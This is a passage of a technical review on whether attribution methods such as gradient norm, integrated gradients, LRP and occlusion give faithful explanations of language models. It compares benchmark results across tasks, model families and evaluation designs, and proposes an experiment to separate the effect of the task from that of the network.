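An average of 7 to 11 tokens preceded the verb in the grammar tests, while 18 to 28 preceded the protagonist's name in the book test. Serrano split each set of book sentences into a shorter and a longer half and compared the methods with random order in each. The gradient norm did not beat random order in any half, and gradient × input beat it in only two, the longer half for Llama 2 and the shorter half for OLMo. Length therefore seems to matter little within the book test. The split is weaker evidence about whether length explains the difference between the tests, because many sentences in the shorter halves were probably still longer than the typical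 grammar sentence.

Mistral's book test was also small. Its 1,000 outputs mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* so often that Serrano found only 38 different books with the right protagonist, which left 19 sentences in each half after the split by length. Llama 2 had at least 100 sentences and showed the same pattern, so the small sample is unlikely to be the main reason for the result.

A bigger problem is that the attributions for books were not contrastive. They explained why the model produced "Dorothy", but not why it produced that name instead of another. In the example above, "character" and "is" help make a name likely, while the title determines which name. A method could correctly give high scores to "character" and "is" and still do badly on this test.

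Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, measured how much this choice matters for grammar. They averaged the inverse rank of the highest-ranked piece of evidence in each sentence, so a perfect method scores 1. The table shows their results for GPT-2, an older language model, on verbs with a distracting noun and on reflexive pronouns, as in "Katherine can't help herself".

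| Method | Verbs: ordinary | Verbs: contrastive | Pronouns: ordinary | Pronouns: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Random order | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

For verbs, the gradient norm does about equally well whether or not the attribution is contrastive. For pronouns, it does better than random order when the attribution is contrastive but much worse than random order when it is not. The same drop occurred between Serrano's grammar and book tests, so the switch to non-contrastive attribution could account for much of the failure on books. A contrastive version of the book test would help settle this, for example by asking why the model named Pip rather than Holden as the protagonist of *Great Expectations*.

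The answer key for books may also be too narrow, because it counts only the title as evidence. In Mistral's sentence "The Name of the Wind by Patrick Rothfuss features the protagonist Kvothe", the author's name is a useful clue too. A model might have memorised a whole sentence, in which case any of its words could prompt the protagonist's name. Serrano searched the web for 20 sentences from each book test and found one exact match, from OLMo, and four near matches, two each from OLMo and Mistral. One could instead remove tokens and measure how much the probability of the right name falls, which needs no answer key.

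*Matryoshka attribution* provides separate evidence that results on agreement may not carry over to other tasks, although it concerns a model's internal components rather than input tokens. On four agreement tasks, gradient × input scored between 1.10 and 1.26 (higher is better), almost the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored 0.14 each time, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. Someone who compared the two methods only on agreement would have concluded that gradient × input, which takes less compute, was just as good.

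### The same rule in different model families

The best method can also change when the task stays the same. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested subject-verb agreement on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The six models, two each from the BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 families, chose the right verb form in 92% to 97% of cases. The researchers computed contrastive attributions for the correct predictions only.

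The study compared gradient methods with LRP and two other methods that decompose the output score:

- LRP treats the attention weights as fixed, so all the relevance goes to the content that they multiply.
- AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the attention weights and the content.
- ALTI-Logit traces the contributions of the attention layers back to the tokens, but leaves those of the other layers where they arise.

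The table gives the share of sentences in which part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
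| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP is best on Llama and ties for first with the gradient norm on the smaller BERT. The gradient norm drops almost to chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences, since the three model families have mostly similar components. AttnLRP does well even though a similar equal split of relevance between gates and content did poorly when LSTMs added numbers. How a method should divide relevance therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the task.

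The lower scores on BERT are misleading because chance is also lower. BERT takes the whole sentence as input, about 30 tokens on average, while the other models take only the part before the verb, about 11 tokens. A random order finds the subject much less often in the longer input. As a result, even gradient × input is well above chance on BERT, though it is at chance on the smaller GPT-2.

The results also depend on the measure. One alternative counts a token as correct if it is in the subject and has a positive score, or is outside the subject and has a score of zero or less. Gradient × input does best on every model by this measure, but it reaches only 0.50 to 0.61, and chance is 0.50. The gradient norm reaches only 0.04 to 0.15 because a norm is never negative, so almost every token outside the subject counts as an error.

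Errors in the answer key can change a method's score as much as the differences between methods do. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), which introduced ALTI-Logit, used the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when the verb belonged to a later subject. Arras and colleagues identified the right subject with a parser, and ALTI-Logit's average inverse rank on the smaller GPT-2 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. Their key still leaves out other clues to the verb's number. The 2023 paper dropped two sets of benchmark sentences because words such as "many" and "most" could also reveal the number.

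This narrower key may partly explain why the gradient norm did worse on Llama 3.2 than in Serrano's test of Llama 2, where quantifiers and earlier verbs also counted as evidence. The models also differ in size and training, and the sentences came from different sources. A developer explaining verb agreement in Llama 3.2 therefore could not rely on the recommendation for Llama 2, although the grammatical rule is the same.

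## Removal and retraining tests across tasks

Most of the tests so far compared attribution scores with an answer key, which ordinary text doesn't have. Removal tests don't need one, so researchers can use them to check whether faithfulness also varies across tasks in ordinary text. In a removal test, researchers mask the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how much the network's accuracy, or its confidence in the answer, falls. If the ranking is faithful, the drop should be larger than when random tokens are masked.

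The test has the same validity problem. Accuracy may fall because the network was never trained on inputs with such gaps, rather than because an important word is missing.

### Masking, retraining and ranking again

Computer vision researchers dealt with this flaw by blanking out the supposedly important pixels in the whole dataset and training a new network on the result. The new network has been trained on images with these gaps, so if its accuracy is still low, the missing pixels must have carried information.

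Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, applied this idea to text and repaired a weakness in it. Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a method correctly ranks "great" first. Once the researchers mask it, the new network can learn to rely on "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high, and a faithful ranking looks unfaithful. Their repair is to rank the tokens again after every round:

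1. Train a network and measure its accuracy.
2. Score the tokens of every example and mask the top 10%.
3. Train a new network on the masked examples and measure its accuracy.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new network, mask another 10%, and continue until nothing is left.
5. Repeat the procedure with random tokens for comparison.

In the second round, a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top, because the new network now depends on it.

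The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves, as a percentage of the area a method would get if accuracy dropped to its floor immediately. Suppose accuracy is 90% with nothing masked and 50% with everything masked. With half the tokens masked, accuracy is 70% if the tokens are random and 55% if the method chose them. The area between the curves is then 7.5 and the largest possible area is 20, so the score is 37.5%. A negative score means that masking the method's choices lowered accuracy less than masking random tokens.

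Madsen and colleagues checked the procedure on one problem with a known answer. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, four of which carried the same signal. Ranking the numbers again after each round gave the same accuracy curve as removing them in the correct order, while ranking them only once did worse.

### Results by dataset

The tests used an LSTM with an attention layer and RoBERTa on eight datasets. SST and IMDB contain film reviews, and Diabetes and Anemia contain hospital records of more than 2,000 words each. In SNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The three bAbI datasets contain artificial stories with questions. For example, a story might describe who went where, and the question might be where one of the characters is. Answering requires one sentence from the story in bAbI-1, two in bAbI-2 and three in bAbI-3.

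The scores in the table are averages over five training runs. The gradient norm is an L2 norm over the vocabulary rather than the embedding. Integrated gradients uses 50 steps from a baseline of zeros.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient norm | LSTM: gradient × input | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient norm | RoBERTa: gradient × input | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
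| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
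| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, as Bastings and colleagues concluded from tests with planted tokens. The ranking of methods reverses most clearly on RoBERTa, where integrated gradients leads on film reviews and the gradient norm leads on the bAbI tasks. The gap between these two methods is larger than the variation between training runs on both film datasets and on bAbI-1 and bAbI-2, but the results for bAbI-3 are much noisier.

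The gradient norm also ranked first when Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in film reviews and tested BERT, which is closely related to RoBERTa. So on this type of network, the norm does best on two kinds of artificial task, but integrated gradients does better on unaltered film reviews. A developer who used planted tokens to choose a method for ordinary reviews might well choose the wrong one. This looks like the Attribution Generalisation problem, although the two studies used different networks and different tests.

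Attention weights do well for the LSTM on every dataset except SST. But in Zhou and colleagues' test on beer reviews, they mostly failed to highlight the grammatical articles that determined the label.

The bAbI-2 and bAbI-3 results are limited evidence because the LSTM answers only 68% and 60% of the questions correctly, so it can't be using the right sentences every time. The negative scores on SNLI are also limited evidence because they come from small differences in accuracy. Masking the whole first sentence lowers the LSTM's accuracy only from 78% to 67%, since the second sentence alone is often enough to answer correctly.

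The masks can also reveal the correct label. The attribution methods explain that label, so they may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. A retrained network can then learn that a visible "bad" means "positive", and its accuracy rises when it should fall. Madsen and colleagues saw such a rise on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, which may partly explain the score of −27.9. They argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

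The number of tokens masked per round matters even more. In a second version of the test, the researchers masked one token at a time, up to ten tokens. On the LSTM, integrated gradients went from best to worst on IMDB, and from worst to among the best on the bAbI tasks. The researchers say their conclusions still hold because faithfulness still depends on the task. That is true, but the two versions would lead a developer to opposite decisions about using integrated gradients on these tasks.

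This is partly because ten tokens make up only about 6% of an average IMDB review, so the second version tests just the top of the ranking. Masking tokens in small steps also handles redundancy better. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, masking ten tokens one by one, chosen by gradient norm, cut accuracy to 30%, while masking about 30 at once left it at 65%.

### A model that accepts masks

Another drawback of retraining is that every accuracy figure comes from a new network, so the result describes a type of network on a task, not the particular network a developer has deployed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) avoids this by training a single network to handle masked inputs. Models such as RoBERTa learn by predicting masked tokens, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked. The paper's fine-tuning procedure leaves half of each batch unmasked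 and masks each example in the other half at its own rate, from 0% to 100%.

The researchers can then mask, rank again and mask further without retraining. They also check whether the masked inputs are in-distribution for the network by comparing its activations on them with its activations on randomly masked validation examples.

One study tested nine methods on 16 datasets and reported very consistent results. Methods that work by masking tokens were more faithful than gradient methods. This suggests less task dependence than in the 2021 study, but the test favours the masking methods because it also masks tokens and measures the damage. One method directly searches for the masking order that does the most damage. Occlusion had a similar advantage in the prompt tests by Ye and colleagues.

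### Fluent replacements

Researchers can also replace the removed tokens with other words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained language models to fill in masked text so that it fits a given label. To test an attribution method, they mask the 10% of tokens that it ranks highest and use one of these models to replace them with words that fit the classifier's second most likely label. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. A faithful method should need fewer replacements to change the prediction.

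The classifier was Gemma with 2 billion parameters, in two versions, one fine-tuned on each dataset and the other a general instruction-tuned model used as it was. An altered text counted as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. On SST-2, 93% to 100% of the texts with mask or unknown-word tokens were abnormal for the instruction-tuned model, compared with 1% to 11% of the editors' texts. For the fine-tuned model, no more than 2.3% of texts were abnormal with any type of replacement.

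They then checked whether different types of replacement rank the attribution methods in the same order. For the instruction-tuned model, only the three editors gave similar rankings. For the fine-tuned model, every type of replacement did, including plain deletion. Fluent text therefore gives more consistent rankings only where gaps seem to disturb the model. But gaps may also disturb the fine-tuned model, despite its low rates of abnormal text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning erases the general knowledge of language needed to detect such changes, so their detector may have stopped working.

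The next table gives the average percentage of tokens masked, over the three editors. Lower is better. AG-News sorts news stories into four topics.

| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG-News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | Instruction-tuned: IMDB | Instruction-tuned: AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
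| Occlusion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm is clearly useful for film reviews but hardly better than random for news topics. Its success on reviews agrees with the planted-token tests on BERT but conflicts with the retraining test on RoBERTa, where integrated gradients did best on the same kind of text. On the fine-tuned model, integrated gradients does no better than random.

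One reason may be that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five integration steps, while the retraining test used 50. *Matryoshka attribution*, which scores components inside the network, tested integrated gradients on one task with a small Qwen model. Going from five steps to ten raised the method's result from 0.25, about the level of a random order, to 1.37.

If the masked slots allow it, an editor can also change the model's answer by writing "terrible" into a positive review, even if the original words in those slots had no effect on that answer. The test then rewards an attribution method for finding good places to insert new evidence, which may not be where the original evidence was.

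### Evidence in one span or spread across a review

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compare three tasks on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model completes a factual sentence in Known 1000, answers a question from a paragraph in SQuAD, and judges a short film review in IMDb. They replace token embeddings with zeros in two runs. The first run zeros the highest-ranked tokens first. The second starts with all embeddings at zero and restores the highest-ranked tokens first. The score is the average probability of the right answer in the second run minus the average in the first.

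| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation, which Jantsch and colleagues developed, sends the predicted word's output weights backwards through the network. DePass traces each token's contribution forwards.

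Several methods are reportedly competitive when one span holds the answer. This is truer of SQuAD, where mean attention comes within 2.4 points of the best method, than of Known 1000. On IMDb, where many words carry the sentiment, the new method leads by 18 points and DePass does worse than random.

Redundant cues would explain much of the change. When tokens were blanked in random order, the average probability of the right answer was 84% on IMDb but only 51% on SQuAD. On IMDb, as with the OR rule, losing some of the cues matters little, so removing the tokens that any method ranks highest does less damage.

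The pattern doesn't hold on Llama 2, where mean attention does best on IMDb (31.9, against 26.3 for the new method) and integrated gradients scores about the same on IMDb (15.9) as on SQuAD (16.2). Jantsch and colleagues report IMDb results only for these two models. They also acknowledge that zero embeddings may themselves be unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

### Internal components and whole distributions

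The test in *Matryoshka attribution* keeps the highest-ranked attention heads and other components as they are, and gives the rest the values they take on a different sentence instead of using blanks. Gradient × input's score again depends heavily on the task. On Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, it scores 0.25 on a templated name task, in which the model completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met at the station, Tom handed the tickets to". It scores 0.90 on simple multiple-choice questions and 1.22 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

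Integrated gradients with ten steps scores 1.59, 1.51 and 1.50 on the same three tasks. Saturation could cause this difference. The method that needs less compute would look almost as good if tested only on ARC-Easy, but on the name task it is no better than a random order.

Researchers also have to choose which output to explain. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of token t as

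‖vᵀJₜ‖₂,

where Jₜ contains the derivatives of the model's final internal state with respect to the token's embedding, and v is a direction in that state. If v is the set of output weights for the predicted word, the result is the ordinary gradient norm of its logit. Their Fisher Scope instead uses the direction in which a small change alters the whole distribution over next words the most. Their Temperature Scope uses the direction that controls how confident the model is.

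The Fisher Scope is close to the contrastive approach from the grammar tests. If two words with output weights w₁ and w₂ share all the probability, the Fisher Scope's direction is w₁ − w₂, and it ranks the tokens exactly as a contrastive gradient norm does.

Liu and colleagues ran removal tests with six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on a translation dataset and on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. The Fisher and Temperature Scopes did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This fits the improvement Yin and Neubig got on pronouns from contrastive attributions.

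### Removal scores without a known maximum

Unlike these tests, Hao's deletion test on formal strings could include the best possible deletion order in its results, because Hao knew the rule. On the counter network, integrated gradients scored 91% of the way from a random order to the best one.

Nobody can do this calculation for the score of 35.1 that integrated gradients got on IMDB with RoBERTa. A method gets a perfect score only if it brings accuracy down to its floor at once, which is impossible if the evidence is spread over a long review, so 35.1 could be close to the best possible score or far below it. The higher scores on bAbI don't show that the methods are more faithful there, since a few words decide each answer and removing them can lower accuracy quickly. Changes in the methods' ranking between datasets are therefore better evidence of task dependence than changes in their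 scores.

Searching for the most damaging order, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar do, estimates the missing maximum. But even the true maximum would not always show which words the network used. Suppose that one classifier uses "liked" only when "great" is missing, while another always uses both words, though either would be enough for the same answer. Both classifiers keep their answers when one word is masked and change them when both are, so a removal test gives identical results for the two, although only the second used "liked" in the original review.

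## Whether the task, the network or the test causes the variation

Suppose a method ranks the correct tokens first on 90% of the inputs in one task but only 50% in another. At least four things could explain the drop:

- **The rule.** The second task may have redundant cues, interactions or cancelling effects that the method's formula handles badly.
- **The network.** The two networks may compute their answers differently, even though both are right.
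- **The answer key.** The second network may not use the tokens that the researchers treat as correct.
- **The test.** The baseline, the settings or the scoring measure may suit the method less well on the second task.

Only the rule belongs to the task itself, and several of these can apply at once.

### The rule

The rule alone can make some methods fail, as when occlusion misses redundant cues. If two networks produce the same output for every text in a task, they must get the same occlusion scores and Shapley values, as long as the altered texts also belong to the task. Their gradients can still differ, as they did for the two formulas for AND.

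Researchers can look for the rule's effect in trained models by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the task. Jantsch and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 and found that most attribution methods performed much worse on film reviews, where many words express the sentiment, than on questions about a paragraph.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran removal tests both with the same network across tasks and with the more common design, a different network for each task. On an instruction-tuned Gemma with fixed weights, masking by gradient norm took 3.4 percentage points fewer tokens than masking in random order on short film reviews, but 1.4 points more on news stories. On versions of Gemma fine-tuned for each task, it took 11.5 points fewer on the reviews and 0.7 points fewer on the news. The norm loses most or all of its advantage on news in both designs, but the difference between tasks is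 more than twice as large when the network also changes. Fine-tuning may have made the test more sensitive, which could explain some of the extra difference.

Even with the same weights, a language model may use different attention heads for a factual question and a film review, so this design doesn't completely rule out the network as the cause.

### The network

Even when a task follows a very simple rule with no interactions between words, a network trained on it can have such interactions. The main attribution methods all agree when a network just adds up separate contributions from each word. But *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) reports experiments on synthetic data in which transformers failed to learn functions of this kind. A likely reason is that attention weights add up to 1, so each extra word takes weight away from the others.

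The clearest evidence that the network matters is Hao's two subsequence networks, which solve the same task but get very different scores. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) found that the best method also depended on the network among trained networks, which classified sentences about the plots of novels as female, male or non-binary. Each sentence came in three versions that differed only in gender, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". One dataset changed all the gendered words, and the other changed only those that refer to the subject. On both datasets, integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT. On a small transformer with one attention layer, gradient × input did best.

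The attribution scores also depended on which parts of BERT were trained. On the dataset with all gendered words changed, four trained versions reached 98.7% to 99.8% accuracy. The gendered words received more of the attribution when Wilming and colleagues had trained the embeddings and the final layer than when they had trained the final layer alone or the whole network. They explain such differences as the result of gender bias left over from pre-training. The small transformer had no pre-training, but it also had far fewer layers than BERT, so comparing the two can't show whether pre-training or the number of layers made the difference.

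### One bracket task, many transformers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied how differently transformers can solve a single task, which is to continue strings of correctly nested brackets with a limit on the depth of nesting. They prove that a two-layer transformer can do this without using the obvious solution of attending to the last bracket that is still open. It only has to make matching brackets cancel, because a closed pair doesn't affect what can come next.

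In "[([]", the next closing bracket must be ")". If the second layer attends equally to every position, the inner "[" adds a vector to the layer's total, and the "]" that closes it adds the negative of that vector. This leaves only the outer "[" and the "(", and later calculations pick the deeper one. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to be equal everywhere, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

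Attention can also be unequal, as long as it meets a balance condition:

(o − c)ᵀ A (p − q) = 0

Here o and c are the first layer's outputs for an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it. The vectors p and q are its outputs for any two closing brackets that might come last in the string, and A is the matrix that determines attention. Under this condition, the ratio of attention on o to attention on c is the same whichever bracket comes last, so the network can scale their contributions to cancel. If the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, then under minor assumptions the condition is necessary and sufficient for the best possible predictions on strings of any length.

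Ordinary training doesn't reliably lead to the obvious solution either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. On one test string, the squared difference between two networks' attention patterns averaged 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

This is direct evidence against using attention weights as attribution scores. In "[([]", only the "(" determines the next closing bracket, but equal attention gives every bracket the same score. The proof has much less bearing on methods that measure a token's effect on the output. If two networks give the same outputs, replacing "(" with "[" has the same effect in both, even if their attention differs. Gradients and LRP could still differ between such networks, but Wen and colleagues studied attention patterns and weight matrices, not input attribution.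 Their trained networks also made many more mistakes on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't all learned the full grammar. Blank tokens might therefore affect them differently.

Random starting points also matter for ordinary text. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compared 100 equivalent versions of CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, on the classification of newspaper texts. In the two short texts it shows as examples, every token had some importance for at least one version. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the initial weights caused more of this variation than any other factor it examined. Madsen and colleagues point out, in their work on inherently interpretable models, that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one of many equally good networks. A study that trains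 one network per task therefore can't separate the effect of the task from that of the random seed.

### The answer key

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that a synthetic dataset isn't enough to establish which features a network uses, because a network can reach 100% accuracy without using all the designed features. They trained an image classifier on just two pictures. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. When they then tested the objects separately, the network classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two centre objects, so its accuracy on the centre objects was at chance level. A faithful attribution method that left out the centre objects would score worse against an answer key that included them.

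This is a weak example for the general argument. With two test pictures, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the network was not trained on pictures with a single object. The objects are also redundant, so the task never required the network to use both. With exclusive-or, a network must use both tokens to get all four combinations right.

Researchers who plant rules in text can partly answer this objection, because their control network, trained without the rule, scores at chance. The main network must therefore be using the planted tokens, but not necessarily all of them. In the test set for the token-in-context rule of Bastings and colleagues, every example contains the context token, so a network that ignored it could still get a perfect score. Their LSTM probably used the context token on the short film reviews, because LIME's precision of 0.84 there means that LIME ranked both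 planted tokens at the top in at least 68% of the examples. Testing the network on examples without the context token would check directly whether it uses that token.

Answer keys based on human judgement are less reliable. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer as before 64% of the time, though a person would usually need the question.

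Wilming and colleagues count a word as correct if it is statistically associated with the label in the data. In their datasets, "kitchen" would be equally common in female and male sentences, but a pre-trained model might still associate it with women. A faithful method would then highlight "kitchen" and score lower for doing so. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that models may interpret their tasks differently than intended, and the default rules they found make this more likely.

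### The test

A method's settings can change its result even when the task and network stay the same. Zhang and colleagues built a network by hand that counts the pixels of each colour in a picture and names the most common colour. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed the faithfulness test with a black baseline, a common default. Both passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. If one task has an obvious baseline and another doesn't, the resulting difference can look like an effect of the task.

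Removal tests have a further problem. Ju and colleagues point out that removing words and measuring the change in output is itself an attribution method, so the test measures how closely two methods agree. They demonstrated this with three methods on film reviews, using BERT:

- Leave-one-out is occlusion by deletion.
- Marg replaces a word with the alternatives that BERT predicts and takes their likelihoods into account.
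- HEDGE keeps a word or phrase, replaces everything else with padding tokens, and measures how far the prediction is from changing.

Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Delete high-ranked words | Replace high-ranked words | Pad low-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method ranks first when the test alters the text the same way the method does. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare attribution methods. The evidence for this is mixed. Marg's lead in the second column is small, and the last column measures whether the high-ranked words are sufficient rather than whether the prediction depends on them. HEDGE also came last in all four tests that deleted or replaced high-ranked words, so part of the ranking didn't depend on the type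 of removal.

They make a related criticism of tests that expect similar texts to get similar attributions. They trained a network to select 20% of the words in a review and classify the review from those words alone, then searched for synonyms that would change the selection but not the predicted label. For 31.8% of reviews, replacing 10% of the words was enough to make the new selection share no words with the original one. A large change in attribution can therefore faithfully reflect a change in which words the network relies on.

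Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Ju and colleagues, but later researchers have tried to improve removal tests rather than abandon them. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) identifies unfamiliar inputs as the tests' main drawback and proposes an alternative. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) criticises the tests for removing each token completely or not at all, which doesn't suit a graded notion of faithfulness. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use fluent replacements. These changes don't remove the circularity, since a test with fluent replacements may still favour attribution methods that also use them.

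A better reply uses the definition of faithfulness by Madsen and colleagues. If researchers claim only that the scores predict the effect of deleting words, deleting words is the right test, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a measure of faithfulness in general. Planted rules avoid this problem because the task determines which tokens are correct.

Zhang and colleagues could check removal tests against a known correct ranking of attribution methods for their colour-counting network. The ranking from a deletion test had a correlation of 0.61 with the correct one, but this fell to 0.47 when they made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. For a test that inserts pixels instead, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

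The measure can also favour some methods by definition. Sarpong and Commey note that one measure of faithfulness checks for completeness, which integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy automatically. Even when the measure favours no method, its values may not be comparable between tasks. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), the size of one such measure depends on the scale of the output and the strength of the perturbation.

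The chance level can also change. Wilming and colleagues measure the share of the total score that falls on the changed words. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", three of the seven words are gendered, and two of those refer to the subject. A method that scored every word equally would get 0.29 on the first dataset, where only the subject's words change, and 0.43 on the second, where all three change. Most methods did score lower on the first dataset, and the lower chance level could account for part of the difference.

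### What each study changed

The table compares the designs of the main studies. "Retrained" means that the researchers trained or fine-tuned a separate network for each task.

| Study | Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jantsch and colleagues | Changed | Same weights | Most methods did much worse on reviews than on paragraph questions |
| Serrano | Changed | Same weights | The gradient norm beat random order on grammar in two of three models, but on books in none |
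| Hao, subsequences | Same | Changed | Integrated gradients went from near the optimum to near chance |
| Lee and colleagues, trigger word | Same | Changed | Occlusion went from 0.08 to 1.00, but the ranking stayed the same |
| Arras and colleagues, verb agreement | Same | Changed | The best method differed between model families |
| Wilming and colleagues | Changed | Changed and retrained | The best method changed with the network but not with the dataset |
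| Bastings and colleagues | Changed | Changed and retrained | The largest reversals were between the LSTM and BERT |
| Madsen and colleagues, retraining tests | Changed | Changed and retrained | On RoBERTa, the best method differed between reviews and artificial stories |
| Ye and colleagues | Changed | Changed and retrained | No gradient method worked reliably across tasks and models |

In Serrano's design, the scoring changed along with the task, because the attributions for books were not contrastive, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Ye and colleagues report that their overall conclusions were the same before and after fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that separate fine-tuning caused the differences they found between tasks.

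### Is "task dependence" the right name?

"Task dependence" is a fair description of what a developer will see, since a method that works on one task may fail on the next, but it describes the cause less accurately. It fits occlusion with redundant cues, where the rule itself causes the failure in every network that follows it. For gradient methods, "model dependence" is often closer, because their accuracy can change completely between two networks that solve the same task. The studies that retrained the network for each task cannot establish whether the task or the network caused the variation.

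### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would use short strings of letters with two possible cues, each of which can be present or replaced by a neutral letter. It would have four steps:

1. Label the same strings according to four rules: sum, AND, OR and exclusive-or. The text, its length and the number of correct tokens then stay the same across tasks.
2. For each rule, use Tracr to compile two programs that compute it differently, and train ten transformers from different random starting points.
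3. Run every network on all four combinations of cues, and set aside any network that makes a mistake.
4. Apply each attribution method with several baselines, and score the results with several measures.

If occlusion misses the cues in every OR network, the rule causes the failure. If gradient × input finds them in some OR networks and misses them in others, the network matters. If a method fails mainly in the networks set aside in step 3, the answer key was wrong for those networks. If the ranking of methods changes with the baseline or the measure while everything else stays the same, the test causes the change.

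Another network could learn all four rules, with a token at the start of each string to indicate which rule applies. Researchers could then compare the rules using the same network weights.

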